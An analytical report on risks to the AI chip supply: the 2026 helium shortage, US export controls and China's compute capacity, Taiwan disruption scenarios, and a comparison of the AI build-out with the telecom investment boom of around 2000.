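GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, expected the shortage to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each quarter of 2026. On third-quarter revenue of $1.9 billion, that is less than $10 million. Its gross margin instead rose to a record 31.4%, and it shipped 7% more wafers than a year earlier, according to *GlobalFoundries Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The shortage may still have cost the company as much as it expected, since *GlobalFoundries revenue rises 13% as data center demand offsets mobile decline* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the higher margin to a shift toward AI networking chips.

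Gas companies rationed helium. In April they told some customers to expect only half their normal supply, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026), but they gave priority to hospitals and chip makers. Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. A chemist told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

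There is no clear sign that chip makers had to ration helium between AI chips and other products. A memory shortage affected phones and computers in 2026, but it began before the war. The effect on hard drives is less certain, because most large ones are filled with helium to reduce drag on the spinning disks. Kara attributes 20% to 50% price increases for these drives to the helium shortage. But Western Digital had already sold out its 2026 production, and hard drive prices had risen by an average of 46% between September 2025 and March 2026, so much of the increase probably came from demand for data storage.

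### Why the factories kept running

**Chip makers could outbid almost everyone else for helium.** They use about 24% of the world's supply, or 46 million cubic meters a year. At the pre-war price, that cost roughly $0.8 billion, or 0.1% of the industry's $791 billion in sales in 2025. At $2,000 per thousand cubic feet, it would cost $3.2 billion, or 0.4% of sales. Party shops and laboratories can't pay four times as much so easily. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* cites Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's, who calls this ability to outbid other buyers the main reason for the industry's resilience.

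This advantage would last through a long shortage. Chip makers use 24% of the world's helium, so if the world lost a third of its supply and they kept all of theirs, other users would have to cut their consumption by 43% on average. Other users can make that cut only once, though. As chip makers' demand grows, there will be less helium left to take from others, and some of it goes to hospitals, which need it for MRI scanners.

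**Stocks gave buyers time to find new suppliers.** TSMC held more than two months' supply of its materials, and the Korean companies had about six months of helium, according to TrendForce. Firstpost (2026) gives four to six months. Both helium figures are surprisingly high, since Richard Brook, a former Air Liquide executive, says chip makers can keep liquid helium for only about six weeks before it warms up. These figures may include gas that suppliers store for the chip makers.

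Gas companies can store far more helium underground. Linde opened a salt cavern in Texas in 2025 that can hold three billion cubic feet (85 million cubic meters). If it had been full, it could have replaced Qatar's output for 16 months. Caverns hold more than the chip industry uses in a year, but suppliers have been drawing them down and can't refill them while the shortage lasts.

**American helium replaced much of what Asia had bought from Qatar.** By July, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Cailian Press reports that American helium exports rose by 70%. In April, Kornbluth had estimated that other sources could eventually replace more than half of the lost supply once the containers were back in use.

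It's unclear how long the United States can sustain the increase, since part of it probably came out of storage. New American plants could help in a longer shortage, but start-ups are struggling to raise the money. A company that builds a plant also risks a price collapse when Qatar returns to the market.

**Recycling reduced how much helium factories had to buy.** TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses. At 85%, it buys only 15 units for every 100 it uses, which makes replacement supplies much easier to find. But existing recycling does not protect a factory from a proportional cut in its purchases. If TSMC's purchases fell from 15 units to 10, it would have to raise its recovery rate to 90% or make a third fewer chips.

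Factories that recycle little helium have more room to improve. Samsung has installed a recovery system on some production lines and could cut its total helium use by about 18.6% if it extended the system to all of them. Recycling is therefore the protection most likely to improve in a longer shortage, though the systems take time to install.

Chip makers could also have prioritized their most profitable products, as several analysts expected, but they don't seem to have needed to. In a longer shortage, doing so would protect AI chips well, because most leading-edge processors still go into other products. TSMC could make fewer phone processors, and the memory makers could make less ordinary memory, before either had to cut production of its AI products.

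### Neon in 2022 and hard drives in 2011

Chip makers faced a similar shock in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Two Ukrainian companies that purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, which older lithography machines need for their lasers, stopped production. Outbidding other buyers helped less than it did with helium in 2026, because chip makers were already the main buyers of neon that pure. Prices rose several-fold, but the factories kept running on stocks, recycled gas and neon from other countries. Helium was also scarce in 2022, when four of the five major suppliers cut deliveries to 45–60% of contracted amounts, according to Physics Today's *Helium is again in short supply*.

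The 2011 floods in Thailand had a much larger effect. Thailand made roughly 40% of the world's hard drives, and the floods shut down several factories, including some that made parts for drive makers elsewhere. Worldwide shipments fell by almost a third in one quarter, and some prices doubled. Computer makers had only a few weeks of drives in stock and could not recycle old ones. They also could not outbid other industries for drives, because most drives already went into computers. Rival drive makers were short of the same Thai parts.

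### When a missing input stops production

The difference between these cases comes down to whether buyers could find enough of the input, and whether their stocks lasted until it arrived.

Suppose a shock removes a share x of the world's supply of an input, and other producers replace a share g of the loss. Chip makers normally use a share c of the supply, and users such as hospitals, whom suppliers also protect, use a share p. If everyone else can be outbid, chip makers can get enough as long as

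c + p ≤ 1 − x × (1 − g)

Chip makers used 24% of the world's helium (c = 0.24), and the world lost 33% of its supply (x = 0.33). Even if other producers replaced none of the loss, chip makers would get enough as long as hospitals and other protected users took no more than 43% of the old supply. If chip makers had used 80% of the world's helium, the same loss would have left them short unless other producers replaced at least two fifths of it.

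A factory also needs enough helium in stock to last until new supplies arrive. If it loses a share m of its supply, a stock that would cover S months of normal use lasts S/m months. The Korean makers lost about 65% of their helium imports, so a six-month stock would last about nine months. If TSMC lost 88% of its supply, a two-month stock would last 2.3 months. Taiwan therefore probably had less time than South Korea and depended more on how quickly American helium arrived.

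Production stops only if the input is essential and either of these conditions fails. A high price alone is very unlikely to stop production. At 100 times the pre-war price, helium would cost the chip industry about a tenth of its sales. That would hurt makers of cheap chips but would not stop a company as profitable as TSMC.

The industry is now more vulnerable to a second helium shock than it was to the first. The table's figures are for a case in which no other producer makes up the loss and nobody uses stored helium.

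| Supply lost | Helium left per year (million m³) | Share that chip makers need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 24% |
| Qatar | 127 | 36% |
| Qatar and Russia | 109 | 42% |
| Qatar and the United States | 46 | about 100% |

With Qatar offline, the United States produces almost two thirds of the remaining helium supply. If a storm or an export ban also cut off American helium, the rest of the world could not supply the chip industry at any price unless hospitals and all other users stopped using it. An export ban would still leave helium for factories in the United States, and Micron and Intel get most of their helium there. The American government is unlikely to impose a ban, since American AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and South Korea. But it has begun to treat helium as a strategic good, and in October it added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal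 financing available to producers.

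## China under export controls and the risk to Taiwan

Chip factories got through the helium shortage of 2026 because other countries still had helium to sell. Chinese AI developers have faced a much longer supply problem because the United States has, since October 2022, restricted their access to the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers everywhere else depend on chips from Taiwan, so a conflict there could leave them with fewer new chips than China gets now.

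### Four years of export controls

Export controls limit Chinese companies' ability to buy advanced AI chips, buy the machines to make them, or order them from a manufacturer such as TSMC, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The rules have changed often, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of the best AI chips and of advanced chipmaking machines |
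| October 2023 | Extends the limits to slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules |
| December 2024 | Adds HBM |
| January 2025 | Introduces worldwide licensing for AI chips, which the next administration declines to enforce |
| April 2025 | Requires licenses for Nvidia's H20, then allows sales again within months |
| December 2025 | Agrees to licensed sales of the faster H200 |
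| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies |

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported. The US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing limits like this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chips now need a license if they are for a data center providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits used for each value. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. A run like Grok 4's needs more than a hundred times as many, so the rule covers any large training run.

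Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government thinks buyers might pass them on to China. American companies operating there are exempt.

The effect of the export controls depends on enforcement, which has been poor. TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, although the rules were meant to prevent this. RAND attributes this to a lack of basic checks on TSMC's customers.

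### How much compute China has

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes chips it made itself. Smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

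Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the training compute of the largest Chinese language models had grown about 3× a year since late 2021, compared with about 5× elsewhere. China's stock of chips also seems to be growing more slowly than the world's. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that Chinese AI capacity would rise from 1,037 to 2,782 exaFLOP/s between 2025 and 2028, or 1.4× a year. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). IDC's forecast is probably too low, because it was made before the United States agreed to H200 sales.

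CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips will provide 23 million. Huawei will therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they will provide less than 4% as much computing power. Demand in China exceeds this output, and Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad (Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

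The chips are weak partly because SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses. SMIC prints fine features by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which is slow and causes more defects. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain about as far behind until at least 2030.

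Memory currently limits production more tightly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's central estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for this year's chips.

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
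| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of what Nvidia is likely to produce that year. Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

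Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could increase its output to 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, on optimistic assumptions about China's memory factories. Nvidia may reach nearly 100 million a year as early as 2028.

Training on Huawei's chips is also difficult because their software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's chips. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips (examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). DeepSeek itself reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026)). That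 is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. Each chip is half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 of them would match about 80,000 H100s.

### The Horinger data center

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

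Cottier and Bye worked this out mostly from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this also indicates how much power the computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three seemed to be running, because the images showed cooling fans moving. Cottier and Bye then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

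Each step adds uncertainty, and Cottier and Bye's 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, which had grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents by late November, according to Epoch AI. Horinger's estimated capacity is about 5.5% of that figure. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but Cottier and Bye found none close to the size of Colossus 2.

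The American lead will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026, nearly two years after xAI opened Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100s.

China has plenty of electricity, so electricity does not explain the gap. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2. China can supply the extra power, but it can't easily make two and a half times as many chips.

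### Only three months behind

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from these figures. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The calculation relies on one testing firm's benchmark scores, and American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap is probably longer.

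China's lag still seems too short for the difference in compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts the compute installed in the United States at about 6 times what is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. If the largest training runs differed by the same factor, and frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, China would be about 13 months behind (ln 6/ln 5 ≈ 1.1 years).

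**Chinese developers rent many chips abroad.** *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because cloud companies publish no figures, but even the low end is eight times Horinger's computing capacity.

**Training one good model takes much less compute than running a whole AI industry.** At a third of full speed, Horinger could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three and a half months, if Huawei's software allowed it. American labs use most of their chips to run experiments and serve customers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they need fewer chips to serve customers. Chinese labs also publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Bresnick (2026) points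 out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centers with American chips then run them for users.

**Labs that follow the leaders can save compute.** They can skip experiments whose results others have published and train their models partly on the answers of better models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese labs have also adapted their training methods to use less compute.

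The three-month gap is therefore good evidence that a lab can stay close to the frontier with a fraction of the leaders' compute. But some of the savings depend on another lab going first, so the gap is weak evidence that the leaders could have managed with as little. It also doesn't show how Chinese labs would do with domestic chips alone. DeepSeek's failed run suggests they would have fallen further behind, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

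The new rental rule may provide a better test. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced strict limits on renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses, the gap would reach 12-fold in 2027. If it instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies, the gap would peak at 7-fold that year. Assuming the same American stock in both cases, Chinese companies would have about two fifths less compute under strict controls. Rhodium Group thinks an outcome between the two is most likely, partly because the American government worries about Chinese retaliation.

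### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced processors, according to Insurance Journal (2026), while Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race* gives the often-quoted figure of about 90%. The two sources probably define "most advanced" differently. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC, which also does nearly all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan.

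Three kinds of event could stop this supply, and they differ mainly in how long production would take to recover.

| Event | State of the factories | Likely length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Some damaged machines and ruined wafers | Days to months |
| Blockade | Intact, but short of fuel and materials | As long as the blockade, plus weeks or months to restart |
| War | Probably destroyed or unusable | Years |

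**Earthquakes** are common in Taiwan, and TSMC builds its factories to withstand them. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. A stronger one directly under one of its main sites could stop production there for months, but the other sites would probably keep working because they are spread along Taiwan's west coast.

**A blockade** would threaten the factories' electricity first. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates a large part of its power. Chinese forces practiced blockading Taiwan's main ports in the Justice Mission 2025 exercise, according to Voronoi. A blockade could also be partial. Doomberg's *Flipping the Script* discusses a scenario by the China scholar Eyck Freymann in which China tightens its control of traffic to the island in small steps,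 none of which immediately breaks a supply chain. Taiwan might keep exporting chips for months while China gained the power to stop the shipments.

A war over Taiwan would probably end with one side destroying much of the island's chip industry, as *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues. China would gain little by capturing the factories, because TSMC's lead depends on the knowledge of its engineers, who might not cooperate. Replacing the factories elsewhere would take at least four to five years, the normal time for a new leading-edge factory, and could easily take longer because ASML makes so few EUV machines.

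### Estimates of cost and likelihood

Sectors that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, or 5.3% of the world's economic output, according to Insurance Journal. Not all of this would be lost, since many of these products use older chips from elsewhere, but a war would also disrupt shipping, trade and finance. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics modeled these effects together and estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in the first year, and a blockade about 5%. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about which countries would join in and what sanctions they would impose.

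A war over Taiwan would badly hurt China too. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from others, and estimated in October 2026 that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the American one. This exposure gives China a reason not to start a war, though governments have started wars that were bad for their economies.

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability that China will attack Taiwan. In an Atlantic Council survey from late 2024, 65% of about 350 experts agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% a year earlier. The 65% is the share of experts who agreed, not their estimate of the probability. Even a 20% chance over ten years would be about 2% a year, which is high for an event that could stop most production of AI chips.

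### What factories outside Taiwan could make

In June 2026 TSMC was investing $165 billion in Arizona, according to The News International's *AI demand is so high 'we can only produce so much'* (2026), and in July it promised another $100 billion. So far only one of its factories there has reached volume production, and the site is still a long way from being able to substitute for Taiwan, according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that American factories would need "a very long time" to meet American customers' demand.

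TSMC does not publish the Arizona factory's output. In 2020 it announced a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, which is less than 2% of the company's total. The factory could be more useful for AI than this share implies, because AI chips need few wafers. About 60 chips of the size Nvidia uses for Blackwell fit on one wafer. If two thirds of them work, a wafer yields 40 chips, enough for 20 Blackwell processors or about 50 H100-equivalents. If the factory made nothing else, it could produce about 12 million H100-equivalents a year, half of what Nvidia will sell in 2026.

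In practice, the Arizona factory would deliver far less at first. Apple and other customers also use it, and its wafers would need advanced packaging, which is mostly done in Taiwan. The factory also uses 5 nm-generation technology, while Nvidia's new Rubin chips need 3 nm, which TSMC doesn't plan to produce in Arizona until the third quarter of 2027.

Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also make advanced processors, and Intel has its own packaging technology. But chip designers would have to adapt their designs to them, which normally takes years. So for the first year or two after a sudden loss of Taiwan's chip production, packaging and design work would probably limit supply more than the number of wafers would.

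### If new supply stopped for a year

Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples every year and new supply then stops completely. The existing chips would keep running, but after one year the world would have a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, and after two years it would have a ninth.

Training compute could keep growing for a while after the stop, because a lab can use more of its chips for its largest run and train for longer. Suppose a lab uses one eighth of its chips for a four-month run when the stop begins. This is plausible, since a record run on the fivefold trend would have taken about a tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. With the same chips, the lab could make its largest run 8 times as big by raising the share to a half (a factor of 4) and extending the run to eight months (a factor of 2). At fivefold growth a year, it would use up this reserve in about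 15 months (ln 8/ln 5 ≈ 1.3 years).

The next table compares the fivefold trend with the largest run the lab could manage if it used the whole reserve. Sizes are multiples of the lab's largest run when the stop begins. Once supply resumes, the stock again triples every year.

| Time since the stop began | Fivefold trend | Possible without a stop | Possible with a one-year stop | Possible with a two-year stop |
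|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 years | 25 | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 years | 125 | 216 | 72 | 24 |
| 4 years | 625 | 648 | 216 | 72 |

If chip supply never stopped, the lab could stay on the trend for about four years before its reserve ran out. If supply stopped for one year, the lab would fall behind just before the end of the second year, after chips had started arriving again, so someone looking only at record training runs might not notice the stop while it lasted. If supply stopped for two years, the lab would fall behind before supply resumed, and its largest run at the end of the second year would be a third of the trend size.

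The reserve may be smaller than this in practice. If a third of the lab's chips serve customers and half are used for one training run, only a sixth are left for all other research, down from more than half. The lab would give up most of the experiments that lead to better methods. It could take chips from customers instead, but with no new chips on the market, customers would pay more than ever for existing ones. If the lab raised the share of chips used for the run only to a quarter, its reserve would last about 10 months.

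Data centers would also still be installing chips delivered before the stop, probably for several months. If chips stopped improving and methods kept getting 3× better a year, the best length for a training run would rise from about 8 months to about 11 (1/ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years), which would extend the reserve by a little over two months.

After a war, factories outside Taiwan would still supply some chips. If they supplied a fifth of the chips normally added, the stock would grow 1.4× in the first year instead of 3×. Once labs had used up their reserves, this reduced supply would limit the growth of training compute until replacement factories opened.

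### Why China is a poor guide

Chinese developers have coped with the controls partly in ways that would not work if Taiwan's production stopped. They could still buy the H20 and later the H200, smuggle other chips and rent the best ones abroad, because factories in Taiwan kept producing millions of chips for everyone else. In a cut-off, every buyer would compete for the same fixed stock. Chinese companies also had enough warning to buy their reserve of HBM before the rules took effect, while an attack on Taiwan might come with too little notice to stockpile anything.

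If a war stopped chip production in Taiwan, American labs would have a big advantage over China's because they would start with most of the world's chips. If the world's stock tripled from about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the United States would hold roughly 35 million at the end of 2026. Chinese factories would probably suffer less from a war than Taiwan's, but at 1 million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need decades to match the American stock. If Huawei reached the optimistic figure of 18 million a year in 2030 and the American stock had not grown in the meantime, it would need about two years. A stop of a year or two in Taiwanese production would therefore leave the American lead largely intact. A longer one could end it unless TSMC's Arizona factories, Samsung and Intel had replaced much of the lost supply.

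## The telecom boom and other technology trends

The growth of AI compute could also stop while chips are plentiful, if the companies buying them decide they have enough. Something similar happened in American telecommunications after 2000. Phone, cable and internet companies had doubled their investment in four years because they expected enormous growth in internet traffic. They then halved their investment, although traffic kept roughly doubling every year.

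### Investment fell while traffic grew

Brogan (2014) added up the capital expenditure of American wireline, wireless and cable companies in *Latest Data Show Broadband Investment Surged in 2013*. The traffic estimates up to 2000 come from *Growth of the Internet* by Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), two researchers at AT&T. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) reports that traffic doubled again in 2001 and grew 85% in 2002.

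| Year | Telecom capex | Internet backbone traffic in December (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $55bn | 1,500 |
| 1997 | $65bn | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | $72bn | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | $92bn | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | $118bn | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | $111bn | about 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | $72bn | about 100,000 |
| 2003 | $57bn | – |

Wireline companies cut capex the most, from $79 billion in 2000 to $25 billion in 2004. The industry as a whole never got back to its peak, even before adjusting for inflation. It invested $94.7 billion in 2023, according to USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024). American data traffic still grew about 420-fold between 2000 and 2013, or 1.6× a year, while annual capex fell by a third.

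Companies could carry this traffic cheaply because most of the expensive work, such as digging trenches and buying rights of way, was already done. An optical fiber can carry dozens of channels, each on its own wavelength of light. Companies could therefore add capacity by installing more equipment at the ends of fibers they already owned, and that equipment kept improving.

### A growth rate that had lasted two years

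The companies built too much mainly because they believed that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. It had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, as the World Wide Web spread. By 1997 traffic was again doubling about once a year, but that February the telecom company WorldCom cited the faster rate in a press release. In April 1998, a Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate by WorldCom's internet unit, UUNet, that "Internet traffic doubles every 100 days" (quoted in Mauch, 2010). Odlyzko (2010) later explained to a mailing list of network engineers that UUNet's executives had mostly meant the capacity of their own network. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* notes that Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the American telecom regulator, also wrote that in 1999 data traffic had doubled every 90 days.

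Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. The main American backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled every three months, growing 16-fold a year, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that this would be 5 megabits a second, day and night, for each of 150 million users, most of whom had modems about a hundredth as fast. Actual traffic was roughly 10,000 times lower.

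Companies also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet was still a small part of it. At the end of 1997, it used 10% of the bandwidth and doubled every year. Private business lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and phone calls used the other 45% and grew 10%. Over four years, total demand therefore grew by a factor of

0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4

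Potential capacity grew about 500-fold over the same four years, according to Odlyzko in *What caused the telecom crash*. Companies laid five times as much fiber, and better equipment let each fiber carry 100 times as much data. If internet traffic had really doubled every four months, total demand would have grown about 410-fold, so the industry was preparing roughly the right capacity for the demand it expected.

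### Borrowed money and suppliers' loans

American telecom companies had $650 billion of debt by the time of the bust, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide figure at over $1 trillion.

Equipment makers provided a small part of the credit. By September 2000, Lucent, then a leading American supplier, had agreed to lend its customers up to $6.7 billion and had $1.3 billion outstanding, according to the annual report quoted in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*. Winstar, a young carrier, owed Lucent $700 million when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 (Treasury & Risk, 2001).

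Used equipment was poor security for these loans. Nortel, a Canadian supplier, extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reports that the highest bid for NETtel's assets two months later was $21.4 million. Suppliers also withdrew credit when their customers most needed it. Nortel reduced its commitments from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in the first three months of 2001. Winstar sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had caused Winstar's bankruptcy by withholding promised loans.

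By 2002, more than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt, according to Communications of the ACM.

### How much fiber lay unused

In June 2001, only 5% of the fiber in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. The research firm TeleGeography later estimated that only a tenth of long-distance fibers carried any traffic and that companies used only a tenth of the possible channels on those, so about 1% of potential capacity was in use.

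These numbers exaggerate the waste. Fiber costs little compared with digging the trench, so it makes sense to bury hundreds of strands at once and equip them only when traffic requires it. Healthy data networks also run far below capacity. Odlyzko (2003) found in *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* that internet backbones typically used 10% to 15% of their capacity, because traffic is uneven and companies have to add capacity in large steps. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* even concludes that companies went too far only in leasing and swapping fiber with each other, not in physically building networks.

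Falling prices are better evidence that supply had exceeded demand. The phone company IDT reported that a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001. A carrier that had borrowed expecting 1999 prices could fill its network and still be unable to repay its lenders.

### AI in 2026 compared with telecom in 2001

| | US telecom around 2001 | AI in late 2026 |
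|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | About 95% of fiber unused | Very little |
| Prices | Bandwidth falling about 60% a year | Rents for some four-year-old chips up 20% |
| Sources of funds | Heavy borrowing by carriers, many of them young | Mostly the cloud companies' own cash, but new debt covers about a third of capex |
| Life of the assets | Decades for fiber | Perhaps 4 to 6 years for chips, decades for buildings |
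| Buyers | About 40 companies with internet backbones | Five cloud companies, which depend heavily on two labs |
| Measured demand | Traffic doubled each year, but builders expected 8- to 16-fold growth | The two labs' revenue grew 3.5-fold in eight months |

The best reason to reject the comparison with the telecom boom is that customers are using the AI chips and paying more for them, whereas telecom prices were collapsing by 2001. AI companies also have better evidence of demand than the carriers did, because revenue is easier to verify than claims about other companies' traffic.

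The cloud companies are financially stronger too. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that investment is now higher relative to depreciation than at the dot-com peak, but that the AI build-out doesn't yet have that period's fragile financing. It identifies the main risk as a shift from cash to debt before the investments pay off. That shift has begun, since the five companies' combined free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter. Still, Amazon or Microsoft could survive writing off a year's worth of chips, which Winstar could not have done.

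A shortage is weak evidence of how much customers will want once it ends. In May 1998, the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States. It announced that afternoon traffic already exceeded 80 of the 90 megabits per second available, and took this as a sign of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. AI companies are also short of capacity now, and nobody knows how much more they would use if that capacity doubled.

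Technical progress could end the shortage faster than construction does. Telecom's excess capacity came mostly from equipment that increased each fiber's capacity 100-fold, and only a little from laying more fiber. Better software already lets each unit of AI computing power do almost 1.8 times as much AI-agent work as it did a year earlier. If demand didn't keep up with such gains, there could be a glut of computing power even if no one built another data center.

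Revenue is also small compared with investment in both booms. American internet revenue was under $25 billion in 2000, when telecom capex was $118 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, and the large cloud companies will invest about $777 billion this year. Investment was therefore about 5 times revenue in the telecom boom and is about 7 times revenue now. Both ratios overstate the risk, because the telecom networks also served a $300 billion phone business and the cloud companies also sell advertising and ordinary computing. But both booms depended on new revenue growing very quickly for several more years, and OpenAI's revenue growth has recently stalled.

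The concentration of buyers could make a fall in spending less likely but more sudden. S&P Global reports that analysts expect the five cloud companies to account for 52% of all capex in the S&P 500 by 2028, up from 30% in 2025. These companies are less likely to go bankrupt than 40 indebted carriers, but two or three of their boards could change the industry's total spending within a quarter.

A glut of AI chips would probably last only a few years, less time than the telecom boom's fiber glut, because chips lose their value much faster. Fiber lasts so long that companies laid comparatively little of it for most of the decade after the boom. O'Trakoun (2025) points out in *Seeing Double* that demand eventually caught up, so the telecom investment didn't go to waste. Owners of surplus AI chips would recover less of their money. Only the buildings and power connections would keep their value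 the way the trenches dug for fiber did.

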